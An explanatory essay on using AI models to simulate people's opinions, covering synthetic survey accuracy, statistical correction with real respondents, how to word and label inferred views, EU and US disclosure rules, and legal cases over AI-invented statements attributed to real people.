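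The simulation was accurate on questions that pollsters ask constantly. It was off by 1.8 points on voting intentions for Congress and 2.1 on approval of President Trump, about as close as a repeat poll. It was off by 12.8 points on how much people had heard about the American strike on Venezuela, which happened after the model's training, and by 11.0 on a choice about the federal budget. Raising the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, because a larger sample repeats the model's bias.

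Party breakdowns were less accurate than the totals, with average errors of 10 to 14 points. This model made Democrats and Republicans too alike, whereas Chen and colleagues' models made political groups too different. Because the error can go in either direction, researchers can't correct it by shrinking every gap between simulated groups.

Simulating individuals may be unnecessary if only the overall percentages matter. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, had models answer tick-all-that-apply questions as up to 500 different people. Across the models and questions in the main analysis, 66 of 128 options were never ticked. With two of the five models, no simulated American had visited an emergency room, although 22.1% of real respondents had. Asking the models what percentage of the population would tick each option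 reduced the average error from 12.4 percentage points to 6.3. Direct estimates also avoid attributing invented answers to a real respondent.

### What happens to "don't know"

Models seldom leave a question unanswered when people would. In its first experiment, Verasight used models to simulate real respondents and offered "Don't know/not sure" in the prompt. About 3% of people chose that option, but the models almost never did, according to FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025). On a less familiar question about zoning rules, the simulation again produced almost no "don't know" answers and showed the wrong side leading.

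For the 2026 simulation, Verasight told GPT-5.4 how often to choose "don't know", suggesting 2% to 5% for presidential approval and 18% to 35% for subjects such as statehood for Washington, DC. This may make the totals more realistic, but the share of "don't know" answers comes largely from the researchers' estimate, so it can't count as a finding about the public.

Many evaluations can't detect the problem because they remove these answers before scoring. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) drops "don't know" and refusals from the human data and rescales the rest to add up to 100%. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* likewise excludes people who opted out of a question or were never asked it. In that survey, three follow-up questions went only to people who had opened their windows, and as few as 36% of respondents gave a valid answer.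 A simulation that answered these questions for everyone would invent an experience for people who hadn't opened their windows.

Suppose 100 people are asked about the four-day week, and 40 support it, 30 oppose it and 30 don't know. The treatment of the last group changes the headline:

| Treatment of the 30 people who don't know | Reported support |
|---|---|
| Report them separately | 40% |
| Remove them | 57% |
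| Have a model choose for them, with 24 assigned to support | 64% |

The second figure is accurate if labeled as covering only people with an opinion. The third includes 24 supporters who don't exist. Real surveys can also create opinions, as when people judged a fictional law, but those respondents at least chose their own answers.

A better design predicts separately whether the person has an opinion and what it is:

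P(support) = P(has an opinion) × P(support, given an opinion)

In the example, that is 0.70 × 0.57, or 0.40. Morris and colleagues suggest such a separate step. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes a related idea for knowledge, in which a second model estimates how likely the person is to know something before the first model may use it. Neither tests the approach on non-response. The first probability is a guess, so the researcher still needs answers from some real people who are free to say "don't know".

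### Correcting simulated answers with real ones

Those real people can also correct the rest of the simulation. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and it descends from a technique that survey statisticians have used for decades. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, give the basic formula:

corrected estimate = average prediction in the large group + average of (real answer − prediction) in the human sample

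Suppose a polling firm has records on 10,500 people and wants to know how many support a four-day week.

1. It picks 500 of them at random and asks them the question.
2. It simulates the other 10,000. The model predicts that 62% support the idea.
3. It simulates the 500 in exactly the same way, without showing the model their answers. The model predicts 61% support, but only 54% really support it, so it overstates support by 7 points.
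4. It subtracts the 7 points from 62%, which gives a corrected estimate of 55%.

The method works even if the model is badly biased, because the same bias appears in both groups and cancels out. The firm can correct the share of "don't know" answers in the same way.

But the firm already had an estimate of 54% from the 500 people alone. The simulation is worth running only if it makes the estimate more precise, which depends on how often the model is right about individuals. With N simulated people and n real ones, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

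Var(prediction) ÷ N + Var(real answer − prediction) ÷ n

Suppose the model is wrong about 75 of the 500, labeling 55 opponents as supporters and 20 supporters as opponents. The net overcount of 35 supporters produces the 7-point overstatement (35 ÷ 500 = 7%). The second variance is 0.15 − 0.07², or about 0.145, compared with 0.248 for the real answers. The corrected estimate has a 95% margin of error of ±3.5 points, against ±4.4 for the 500 people alone. The firm would have needed about 790 interviews to match that margin without the model.

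If the model is instead wrong about 135 people, 85 in one direction and 50 in the other, the overstatement is still 7 points and the corrected estimate is still 55%. But the margin of error is ±4.6 points, slightly wider than it would be without the model. In this example, yes-or-no predictions help only if they are correct for at least about 76% of people.

Firms can relax that requirement by using probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions, or by giving weak predictions less weight. If the predictions are well scaled and the simulated group is very large, interviewing n people gives about the same precision as interviewing n ÷ (1 − R²) people without predictions, where R² is the share of the variation in real answers that the predictions explain. With an R² of 0.10, 500 interviews are about as precise as 556 would be without predictions.

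Language models have produced smaller gains than that in practice. Wei and Zhu tested 83 questions from the GSS and a national health survey, using census data on more than three million people as the large group. For estimating population averages, the best language-model predictions helped as much as adding 2.6% to 2.8% more respondents, or about 14 people in a survey of 500. Conventional statistical models trained on earlier answers helped as much as adding about 7% to 12%. The language models had only demographic details, and none was among the strongest available, so richer records and better models may do more. The main advantage of language models over conventional ones is that they can predict answers to a new question, for which no earlier answers exist.

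The method needs some real answers to every question, so a firm with a limited budget should collect a small number of answers to each one. Bang and colleagues compared two ways of collecting 50 answers per question, using a simpler method that averages a model's estimate with the human result. Asking 50 people every question gave estimates as accurate as those from 81 respondents. Asking 100 people half the questions each, and using their answers to help the model predict the other half, gave estimates as accurate as those from 72.

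### When the correction gains nothing

The correction can fail if predictions are weak or if the people who reply are unrepresentative. If the 500 people who reply are unusually keen on free time, the corrected estimate will be too high, and simulating more people won't help, because the method treats those 500 people's answers as the truth about everyone.

A correction for the whole population can also be wrong for a group within it. A model that overstates support by 7 points overall might overstate it by 20 among older people and understate it among the young. The firm needs enough real answers from each group it reports on, because a correction based on ten older people would be too noisy to use.

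The firm also learns nothing about the man in the survey from the correction, because subtracting 7 points from the total doesn't change his simulated answer. Even in the successful example, the model was wrong about 15% of individuals. The firm should therefore delete the individual predictions once it has the total, or at least keep them separate from respondents' real answers, so that nobody later treats a prediction as part of someone's record.

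### Questions to leave out

A researcher should leave a question out of a simulated survey in any of these cases:

- A recent survey asked the same thing. For poll questions repeated within five weeks, Bang and colleagues found the earlier result worth 286 respondents, while models on their own were worth 18 to 86.
- The question concerns something that happened after the model's training, or local conditions that the record doesn't cover.
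- In a small human pilot, more people say "don't know" than separate the two leading answers. In the example above, 30 people didn't know and the lead was only 10, so the model's guesses about them could decide which side appeared to be ahead.
- No simulated person chooses an option that people in the pilot do choose.
- The results will describe a group with too few real respondents to correct the model, or a population that has written little online.
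- The purpose is to study how answers relate to each other, and nobody has checked the simulated relationships against real ones.
- The corrected estimate is no more precise than the human sample alone. The researcher should then publish the human result.

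## Wording the answer and disclosing that it is a guess

When a chatbot guesses, the sentence that gives the answer has to show that it is a guess, because people read replies quickly and repeat them from memory. In a survey dataset, a researcher can instead mark simulated answers in a separate column.

### Three separate disclosures

An employee who asks the executive's chatbot about a four-day week needs to know three things:

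- *This is an AI.* A model wrote the words.
- *This AI is not the person.* The executive hasn't read or approved the reply.
- *This answer is a guess.* Nothing in her record answers the question, so the model inferred the reply from something else.

These are easy to confuse. A model that repeats the executive's memo word for word is an AI but isn't guessing, while her human assistant might guess her opinion. An employee who knows that a model writes the replies may still assume that the executive checks them, or that each one comes from something she wrote.

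A heading such as "AI version of our chief executive" makes only the first point clearly. Ask Me Anything makes all three by telling visitors that its AIs are "not the person themselves" and labeling each reply *Known*, *Inferred* or *Unknown*. None of the laws described below requires this much disclosure.

### One guess in five wordings

Suppose the model infers from the executive's 2023 email on working hours that she would accept a four-day week if someone still answered customers' calls on Fridays. It could tell the employee this in several ways, or decline to:

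| Wording | Reply |
|---|---|
| First person, unmarked | "I'm open to a four-day week, as long as someone answers calls on Fridays." |
| First person, hedged | "I'd probably be open to a four-day week, as long as someone answers calls on Fridays." |
| Third person | "She would probably be open to a four-day week, as long as someone answers calls on Fridays." |
| Third person, with the evidence | "She hasn't commented on a four-day week. She would probably be open to one if someone answered calls on Fridays, because in May 2023 she let teams choose their own hours on that condition." |
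| Refusal that offers the record | "She hasn't commented on a four-day week, so I can't tell you her view. In May 2023 she wrote that teams could choose their own hours if someone answered calls from Monday to Friday." |

The unmarked reply gives the employee a clear position and hides the fact that she never took it.

The employee will probably misread the hedged first-person reply, even though it looks more honest. The model is uncertain because it doesn't know what she thinks, but in her voice "probably" sounds like her own doubt. The employee may conclude that she is leaning towards yes and that a good argument would persuade her. If she is firmly against the idea, the reply is wrong about both her answer and how sure she is of it. "I haven't made up my mind" is worse still, because the model would be attributing indecision to her without evidence.

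In the third person, "probably" describes what the speaker knows about her. The employee still can't tell whether it means 55% or 95%, or what the guess is based on. A percentage would help only if the builder had checked it against held-out questions. In the crowdsourcing study by Chan and colleagues, GPT-4o was far too confident, and an employee who saw percentages like that would trust the answers too much.

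Adding the evidence lets the employee judge the guess. The email is more than three years old, and it concerns which hours people work, not how many. But a real quotation can make a weak guess look well founded. In the study of 25 dilemmas, passages that seemed relevant often pointed to the wrong choice. A model can also pick the passages that suit its answer, so the reply should include the strongest evidence against the guess, if there is any.

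Refusing to answer keeps the model's guess from spreading, though the employee may make the same guess from the email. It also hides the fact that the model had an estimate, which matters if the employee has to decide something today. A refusal needs to be in the third person as much as a guess does, because "I'd rather not comment on that" in an executive's voice sounds like the executive is hiding an announcement.

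Citing evidence is especially important for the daughter's chatbot because its evidence is her own description of her father. If it tells her that he would have wanted her to take the four-day job, she may hear this as independent support for what she already believed. It can remind her of the source by saying, "You told me that he always put family before money, so he might have liked the extra day at home."

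### Whether people notice and understand the label

Even a carefully worded label only helps if people notice it. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), user tests in several member states during the design of the EU's icons for AI-generated content found that icons with an explicit word such as "modified" did significantly better on noticeability and clarity. Freshfields gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so the result supports using words but doesn't show how many people would still miss them.

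The icons also indicate only how the content was made, so a person can understand "AI-generated" and still believe that the executive holds the labeled opinion. The result doesn't show what people remember a week later, or whether they trust the executive's chatbot less after seeing a label.

The third person doesn't guarantee understanding either, as the man who called his third-person chatbot Grandpa showed.

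A company can test its wording before launch by showing each version of the reply to a different group of staff and asking them a week later whether the executive has said she is open to a four-day week. Everyone who answers yes has misunderstood or misremembered. If 40% answered yes with one wording and 20% with another, a test with about 80 people per group would detect the difference four times out of five.

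Labels also lose their value when they appear on everything. Suppose that 70 of every 100 replies restate the executive's memos and 30 are guesses. A permanent banner reading "AI can make mistakes" leaves the employee with a 30% chance that any given reply is a guess, exactly as before. Now suppose the system flags individual replies, catching 27 of the 30 guesses and wrongly flagging 7 of the 70 restatements:

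chance that a flagged reply is a guess = 27 ÷ (27 + 7) ≈ 79%

chance that an unflagged reply is a guess = 3 ÷ (3 + 63) ≈ 5%

The flags are far more informative than the banner, but they make the three missed guesses more dangerous. Once staff learn that the chatbot flags its guesses, they will take an unflagged reply as something the executive said. A builder whose chatbot can't flag guesses reliably should therefore be cautious about promising that it will.

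### What survives a copy or a screenshot

Suppose the chatbot shows a small grey *Inferred* label above each guess. If the employee copies only the sentence below it into a team chat, the label is lost. A screenshot keeps the label unless the employee crops it out. When a colleague then tells someone else, "She's fine with four days if the phones are covered", even a careful listener has no label to check.

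The wording determines how much of the warning remains when an employee copies the reply. An unmarked first-person reply will read as a quotation from the executive, and hedging it will only make her sound hesitant. A third-person reply will still read as somebody's opinion about her. The version with evidence is safe if the employee copies all of it, but they might copy only the second sentence. A builder can prevent that by putting the gap in her record and the guess into one sentence: "She hasn't commented on a four-day week but would probably be open to one if someone answered calls on Fridays." The employee can still cut the first half, but would have to do so deliberately.

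Invisible marks help less with text than with pictures. An image file can carry metadata about its origin, but a copied sentence can't. Developers can watermark text by building a faint statistical pattern into the model's choice of words. Freshfields explains that companies that sign the EU's code of practice must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) but may leave shorter text unmarked. Every reply in the table above is much shorter than that.

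The code doesn't require signatories to provide tools that recognise AI content after someone has removed its marks. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* explains that these tools are not yet mature enough. Even a watermark that survived copying would show only that a model wrote the sentence, not whether it was a guess or an accurate summary of a memo.

A log is more useful here. According to the law firm PLMJ, the code treats logging as better suited to text than fingerprinting, which identifies content by its distinctive features, though neither is enough on its own to meet the law. The executive's company could store each reply with its date, its grade of support and the passages behind it, and end the reply with a short visible reference such as "(AI guess, no. 4127)". The reference would survive copying and most screenshots, but it wouldn't help when someone repeated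 the reply in conversation. Anyone who doubted a reply could use its reference to look it up in the log.

### What European law requires

The transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. A late amendment postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 but left Article 50 almost unchanged, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The change gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

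The main duty for chatbots falls on the provider, which can be a company that builds a system for its own staff. The provider must ensure that people are "informed that they are interacting with an AI system". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the Commission's interpretation of this duty, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the law. One prominent notice before the conversation is usually enough, but a notice buried in the terms and conditions isn't, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant". Where users may become emotionally attached, as the daughter might, the Commission expects that providers will probably have to repeat the notice.

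The executive's company may not need to give even that notice. The duty doesn't apply when it is obvious that the other party is an AI, and the Commission's examples include an internal assistant for trained employees who know they are using AI. The company would find it harder to claim this exception if the chatbot had the executive's photograph and a convincing copy of her voice. Whether or not the exception applies, training employees to recognise an AI doesn't help them tell which of its answers are guesses.

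The guidelines go further for agents that deal with other people on someone's behalf, which should disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". A client who receives an email from the executive's agent then learns whom to hold responsible. But the disclosure doesn't show whether the executive has approved the delivery date in the email, and her name may make a guess look more authoritative.

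The Commission's rule for services that mix human and AI replies is the closest it comes to a label for each answer. If the executive answers some questions herself and her chatbot answers the rest, the provider must identify each AI reply, unless a person has properly reviewed and sent it. Because the rule divides replies by who wrote them, the chatbot's summary of a memo and its guess about the four-day week would carry the same notice.

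Two further duties depend on the format. Providers must put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, audio and video, and the Commission includes digital twins of people. It excludes systems that only reproduce existing material, so a museum that plays a survivor's recorded answers wouldn't have to mark them. Organisations that use AI professionally must also "disclose that the deep fake content has been artificially generated or manipulated". One of the Commission's examples of a deep fake is a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees, which would carry the same label whether she had approved the script or a model had invented it.

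Text can't be a deep fake under the Act. A separate duty covers AI text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, but not a chatbot's private reply or a message on a company's internal network. Published text is exempt if someone reviews its substance and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. A company could therefore have its communications director review an AI-written article on working hours, then publish it under the executive's name without an AI label, even if the executive hadn't read it. Other laws might still apply. The Commission notes that consumer law bans misleading claims about a product's main characteristics, which could apply to a service that sold invented opinions as a dead parent's real ones.

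The code of practice is one voluntary way for companies to meet the mandatory marking and labelling duties. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*. An early draft would have required organisations to use a common classification that separated fully AI-generated content from AI-assisted content. The final version dropped that requirement but still offers separate icons for the two.

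### What American states require

By June 2026, 11 US states had passed laws on consumer chatbots, according to Eichen and Leong in *Chatbot laws*. These laws mostly require companies to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to protect users, especially children, from harm.

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires providers to tell users repeatedly that they are "not communicating with a human", according to Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025). California's companion law took effect on 1 January 2026, and Oregon's and Washington's take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*.

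Whether these laws cover a simulated person depends on how people use it. Washington's definition, quoted by Mayer Brown (2026), includes a system with human-like responses that can "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". A chatbot of the father that talks to his daughter every week fits that description well, and better than the executive's chatbot, which answers occasional questions about company policy. If the father's chatbot counts as a companion, its provider must tell the daughter that it isn't human. She already knows that, and the notice doesn't help her judge whether her father would have said what the chatbot wrote.

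Utah's rules depend on the subject instead. *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* describes a duty to make a "prominent" disclosure in higher-risk interactions, such as those involving financial, health or legal services, even if the consumer doesn't ask. A simulation of a well-known financial adviser that suggests a fund might have to disclose that it is an AI, but not that the adviser never recommended that fund.

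State laws on digital replicas mostly govern who may copy a person's face or voice. They are relevant to whether a company may build the simulation, but much less so to how the simulation should word a guess.

### What survey researchers must disclose

Professional codes for survey research come closer to the third disclosure. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which members of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) amended in June 2026, covers data that AI has "generated, inferred or modeled", and names digital twins and silicon responses as examples. Under the code, such responses don't count as participants, and cases created this way "must be identified as having been created through artificial intelligence". Researchers shouldn't call the results a poll or a survey. If a sample mixes people and simulations, they must make clear that not every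 participant was human.

Researchers must also describe how they generated the responses, what they used AI for, and at which steps a person checked its work. AAPOR (2026), in the draft it sent to members, justified naming the source of responses as a way to be open about the method and whether the data are authentic.

The code therefore does cover inferred views, but mainly at the level of the whole study. Suppose 500 people complete a survey, but only 200 answer a question on the four-day week, and a model fills in the other 300 answers. The researcher must disclose that AI generated some of the data and report the number of human responses from each source of participants. The code does not expressly require that count for each question. A headline of "58% support a four-day week" could therefore appear above a correct statement that 500 people took part, even though a model supplied three-fifths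 of the answers to that question. Writing "58% (200 people's answers and 300 AI estimates)" would prevent readers from assuming that all 500 people answered it.

ESOMAR, a worldwide association of market researchers, publishes a code with the International Chamber of Commerce that requires more disclosure to clients than to the public. ICC/ESOMAR (2025) defines a "synthetic persona" as a digital representation that mimics real people or groups. Researchers must tell the client when they use one and state "the extent of human oversight". They must also separate findings from their own interpretation, and an inferred answer arguably belongs with the interpretation. In published findings, researchers have to disclose AI or synthetic data only if it played "a significant role", so a few hundred filled-in answers in a large study might go unmentioned.

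The man in the opinion survey also has an interest in knowing that a model may answer for him. The Insights Association's *Code in Action*, guidance for American market researchers, warns that participants may not reasonably expect their data to contribute to simulated respondents, and advises that consent wording account for this. A sentence such as "We may use your answers to estimate how you would answer other questions" would tell him before he starts the survey.

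The table sets each rule against the three disclosures.

| Rule | In effect | This is an AI | This AI is not the person | This answer is a guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duty for chatbots | 2 August 2026 | Yes, unless obvious | No | No |
| EU guidelines on agents | Non-binding, July 2026 | Yes | Partly: names whom the agent acts for | No |
| EU machine-readable marks | 2 August 2026; older systems, 2 December 2026 | Yes, to software | No | No |
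| EU deep-fake label | 2 August 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| New York companion law | 5 November 2025 | Yes, repeatedly | No | No |
| California companion law | 1 January 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| Oregon and Washington companion laws | 1 January 2027 | Yes | No | No |
| AAPOR code | June 2026 | Yes | Yes: a simulation is not a participant | For the study, not each answer |
| ICC/ESOMAR code | 2025 | To clients; to the public if significant | No | For the study, not each answer |

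## When an invented view is taken for the person's own

Labelling invented views matters because readers often can't recognise them otherwise. Even people who know someone's work well can mistake a model's answer for that person's own.

### Readers who couldn't pick out Daniel Dennett

In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2023) tested this with the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on 15 of his books and 269 of his articles. Dennett answered ten philosophical questions, and the model answered each of them four times. For each question, readers saw all five answers and tried to pick out Dennett's.

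| Readers | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| 25 experts on Dennett's work | 51% |
| 302 readers of philosophy blogs | 48% |
| 98 ordinary research participants | 24% |
| Random guessing | 20% |

The researchers had expected the experts to get 80% right. On two of the ten questions, more experts chose one of the model's answers than chose Dennett's.

The four invented answers to each question together attracted 49% of the experts' choices, or about 12% each, so any one of them passed as his far less than half the time. But unlike an employee using the executive's chatbot, the experts knew that four of the answers were fake and could compare them with a real one, which made the fakes easier to spot. GPT-3 is also several generations old, and a current model would probably write a more convincing imitation.

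One of the model's most successful answers misstated Dennett's view. The question was whether anyone could ever build a robot that has beliefs. The model's answer was that some robots already had them, and 11 of the 25 experts took this for Dennett's. Only five chose his real answer, in which he denied that today's smart machines have beliefs.

The experts had good reason to be fooled, as Schwitzgebel explains in *DigiDan's "Mistake"* (2025). Dennett was famous for arguing that a thing, even a chess machine, has beliefs if ascribing beliefs to it is an effective way to predict what it does. He became much more sceptical about AI late in life, but his writing about AI from those years was a small part of everything he published. The model's answer was faithful to most of the record but still misattributed a view to him, and knowing the record well made the mistake harder to spot.

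Schwitzgebel thinks a model's builder should be able to give the person's recent writing more weight, but warns that relying too heavily on a small body of work could produce strange or unstable results. Dennett was unusually prolific, but few people leave enough late writing to outweigh what they said for decades.

### A magazine, a radio station, a courtroom and a writing tool

In April 2023 the German magazine *Die Aktuelle* advertised "Michael Schumacher, the first interview!" on its cover, but an AI had generated the answers. The cover hinted at this with the words "it sounds deceptively real", according to theScore's *Schumacher's family wins case against publisher over fake AI interview*. The former racing driver has not appeared in public since a skiing accident in 2013 left him with a serious brain injury, and his family keeps his condition private.

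Schumacher's family threatened legal action. The publisher, Funke, apologised, dismissed the editor and paid the family €200,000, as Cyprus Mail's *Schumacher's family win compensation for AI interview* (2024) reports. Press Gazette explains that the payment was a settlement, which some newspapers mistakenly called a court victory, and that it became public when the editor challenged her dismissal. A labour court found that Funke had dismissed her unfairly, and Funke appealed. Because of the settlement, no court had to decide whether the interview itself was lawful.

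The case of Wisława Szymborska, a Polish poet and Nobel laureate, differs because the radio station that simulated her had permission. In October 2024 OFF Radio Kraków relaunched with AI presenters and told listeners that AI created almost everything on the channel. One presenter "interviewed" a simulation of Szymborska, and the foundation that manages her estate had authorised the programme, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish broadcaster shuts down AI-run radio station after a week* (2024). Polskie Radio reports that the simulated poet discussed that year's Nobel Prize winner. Szymborska died in 2012, so she could not have had any opinion of the award.

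Lawyers asked whether the programme violated her personal rights. Michał Rusinek, who runs the foundation, had reportedly agreed to the use of her voice, but according to the AI Incident Database he called the result "horrible" and said it made her sound "bland" and "naïve". The station dropped the AI format after a week. It had planned to run it for up to three months and to include an interview with Józef Piłsudski, a statesman who died in 1935. The simulated interview wasn't the only reason for the change, as more than 23,000 people signed a petition that Newsday describes as a protest against replacing media workers with machines.

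The third dispute has gone furthest in the courts. Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, a US Army veteran, during a road rage confrontation in Arizona in 2021. At the sentencing hearing in May 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI likeness of her brother told Horcasitas that he believed in forgiveness. Gault (2026) reports in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* that Wales wrote the script herself and meant it to sway the judge. The model supplied only the face and voice, so it was Wales who extrapolated her brother's views.

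The figure on the screen began by introducing itself as a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI that uses my picture and my voice profile", according to WBHM's *After an Arizona man was shot*. The judge, Todd Lang, still responded to the words as Pelkey's. He said "I loved that AI", then spoke of Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness". He sentenced Horcasitas to 10.5 years, the maximum, although the prosecution had asked for nine.

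On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. The state had argued that the video was reliable because Wales had been close to her brother, believed he would have said these things, and had based them on views consistent with something he once wrote. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), the judges answered that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between the family's belief and the victim's own voice. They noted that the figure had also called the video "a true representation" of Pelkey. "No disclaimer could cure that error," they wrote. The real footage of Pelkey in the same video was permissible.

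Wales says she is ready to read the same words aloud at the new hearing. "Chris's sentiment does not change", she told Gault. "The delivery method will." If she does, the judge will hear a sister's belief about her brother and can weigh it as that. This is the difference between wording a guess in the third person and wording it in the first, and here it was serious enough that the judges overturned a prison sentence. The ruling is a limited guide for chatbots because it concerns fairness to a defendant in one state's criminal courts, and the judges could not tell exactly how the video had affected the sentence.

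Paying users of Grammarly, the writing software, could submit a text to its Expert Review feature and receive AI feedback "inspired" by named experts, from Stephen King and Steven Pinker to little-known academics, some of them dead. None of them appears to have given permission, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities*. A disclaimer, quoted in Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*, said that the names "do not indicate any affiliation with Grammarly or endorsement by those individuals". That rules out endorsement, but a user could still believe that King would have given the same advice.

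Julia Angwin, a journalist whose name the tool used, filed a proposed class action against Superhuman, Grammarly's owner, in New York federal court on 11 March 2026. Her complaint, as quoted in ClassAction.org's *Grammarly Lawsuit Alleges Software Uses Names of Journalists, Authors*, accuses the company of using the experts' published work to produce "writing advice that these experts did not give". Grammarly withdrew the tool amid the backlash.

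### How a misattributed view does harm

The simplest harm is to the person's reputation, and even a view that isn't shocking can cause it. Angwin, who edits for a living, wrote that one of the first things she saw from the service was an awkward sentence. A customer who gets clumsy edits under an editor's name may reasonably think less of the editor. Rusinek similarly complained that the radio station had made Szymborska, a witty poet, dull. He didn't accuse it of giving her offensive opinions.

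A living person also has to decide how to respond. Suppose the executive's chatbot tells staff that she favours a four-day week when she hasn't made up her mind. If she denies it, staff will conclude that she opposes the idea. If she confirms it, she has announced a policy before speaking to her board. If she keeps quiet, employees will assume the chatbot was right. Before the chatbot replied, she could take no public position, and no correction can fully restore that option.

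She may even come to hold the view. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, had people rate their agreement with moral statements, then secretly reversed the meaning of two statements so that the ratings expressed the opposite opinion. When the researchers asked for reasons, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed statement as their own, and many argued for it. The executive's situation is somewhat different, because those participants thought they were looking at their own answers. But someone who lets an agent write hundreds of messages a week may not remember which opinions were their own and which came from the agent.

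An invented view can mislead a family in ways that cost money. If the daughter's chatbot says her father would have wanted to keep the house, and her brother wants to sell it, the invented claim supports her side of the argument. Her brother can't test the claim, and he may suspect, with some justification, that it repeats what his sister typed in.

Voters are a larger audience and have less personal knowledge to check a claim against. In January 2024 OpenAI suspended the account of Delphi, the start-up mentioned earlier, over Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated the American presidential candidate Dean Phillips. A group supporting Phillips had commissioned it. A candidate's silence on a subject is often deliberate, since any position would lose some votes. A simulation that answers anyway gives voters a promise the candidate never made, and an opponent can quote it.

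Peng and colleagues found that simulations are less accurate for people with unusual views. The mistakes also tend towards the stereotype, which makes them easier to believe. If a simulation says that a young union member supports a four-day week when she opposes it, her colleagues will find the simulation's answer more plausible than her denial. Experts on Dennett made the same kind of judgement when they passed over his real answer because it didn't sound like him.

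### Defamation and false light

Few courts have ruled on simulated opinions, so any view of how they would treat a labelled guess is partly a prediction. The most familiar claim is defamation. The details vary by country, but the person generally has to show that someone made a statement about them to a third party and that it damaged their reputation. American law also requires some fault by the speaker, and public figures must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility.

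Most invented views wouldn't support a defamation claim because holding them isn't disgraceful. Supporting a four-day week, for example, does little harm to anyone's reputation. It would be different if the executive's chatbot said in her voice that mothers make unreliable managers. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), where a psychoanalyst accused a journalist of inventing quotations, the US Supreme Court explained that a false quotation can injure someone in two ways. It may attribute a false factual claim to them, or the mere fact of having said such a thing may reflect badly on them.

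The same judgment helps builders who label their guesses. The court accepted that quotation marks don't always indicate a person's actual words, for example in a work acknowledged as docudrama or historical fiction. A Georgia court took a similar approach to chatbots in 2025, when it ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzlement. The judge relied partly on OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and partly on the journalist not having believed the claim. Those arguments would be weaker for a company that has told its staff to consult its chatbot.

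A label isn't a complete defence either. The Supreme Court held in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) that a speaker can't escape liability just by adding "in my opinion" to a statement that implies a false fact. "She would probably find a reason to dismiss anyone who got pregnant" is labelled as a guess, but it still suggests that the chatbot has seen support for it in her record. Giving the evidence accurately is safer, because readers can then see that the guess rests on, say, one remark about staffing in 2023.

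Many American states recognise a related claim called false light, though some, including New York, don't. It covers publicity that gives a false impression of someone, even a flattering one, if a reasonable person would find it highly offensive and the publisher knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was. A reply to a single employee probably isn't publicity, but a public chatbot telling thousands of visitors that a devout Catholic supports abortion might well qualify.

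Context also affects whether people take an invented view for the person's own. In 2018 a California appeals court rejected a false light claim by the actress Olivia de Havilland over a television drama that showed her giving an interview that never took place. The judges thought that viewers understood how docudramas work and that the portrayal wasn't highly offensive. An obvious performance, like the student's argument between Churchill and Napoleon, should be safe for the same reason, but the executive's chatbot isn't an obvious performance.

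German law protects people from invented words more directly. In 1973 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld damages for Princess Soraya, a former wife of the Shah of Iran, after a magazine printed an interview with her that its author had made up. In a 1980 case, the court added that the right of personality can protect people from being credited with statements they never made, if the statements distort how they choose to present themselves to others. These rulings help explain why Funke might have preferred to settle with the Schumachers. A clearly marked third-person guess doesn't attribute a statement to the person, so it would probably be lawful in Germany unless it intruded on private matters such as health. An AI label on a first-person reply is a weaker protection, because the reply still reads as a quotation.

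### Rights in a name or likeness

Angwin's case involves a different kind of right. New York law forbids using a living person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent, and many other states have similar laws, often called a right of publicity. The person doesn't have to show that the words were false or damaging. Even advice identical to what Angwin would have written could infringe the right if the company used her name to sell it.

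A label therefore helps the company much less here than in a defamation case. "Angwin did not write or approve this" corrects a false belief about the advice, but the company is still using her name to attract subscribers. The company would have a stronger defense if the name appeared in news, criticism or scholarship, which these laws generally do not restrict. Schwitzgebel's experiment was research done with Dennett's agreement, while Expert Review was a feature for paying customers.

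The protection can cover flattering inventions. In 1967 New York's highest court ruled for the baseball pitcher Warren Spahn against the publisher of a biography for children full of made-up dialogue and thoughts. The book made Spahn look better than he was, but the judges found that the author had used Spahn's name to sell what was largely fiction.

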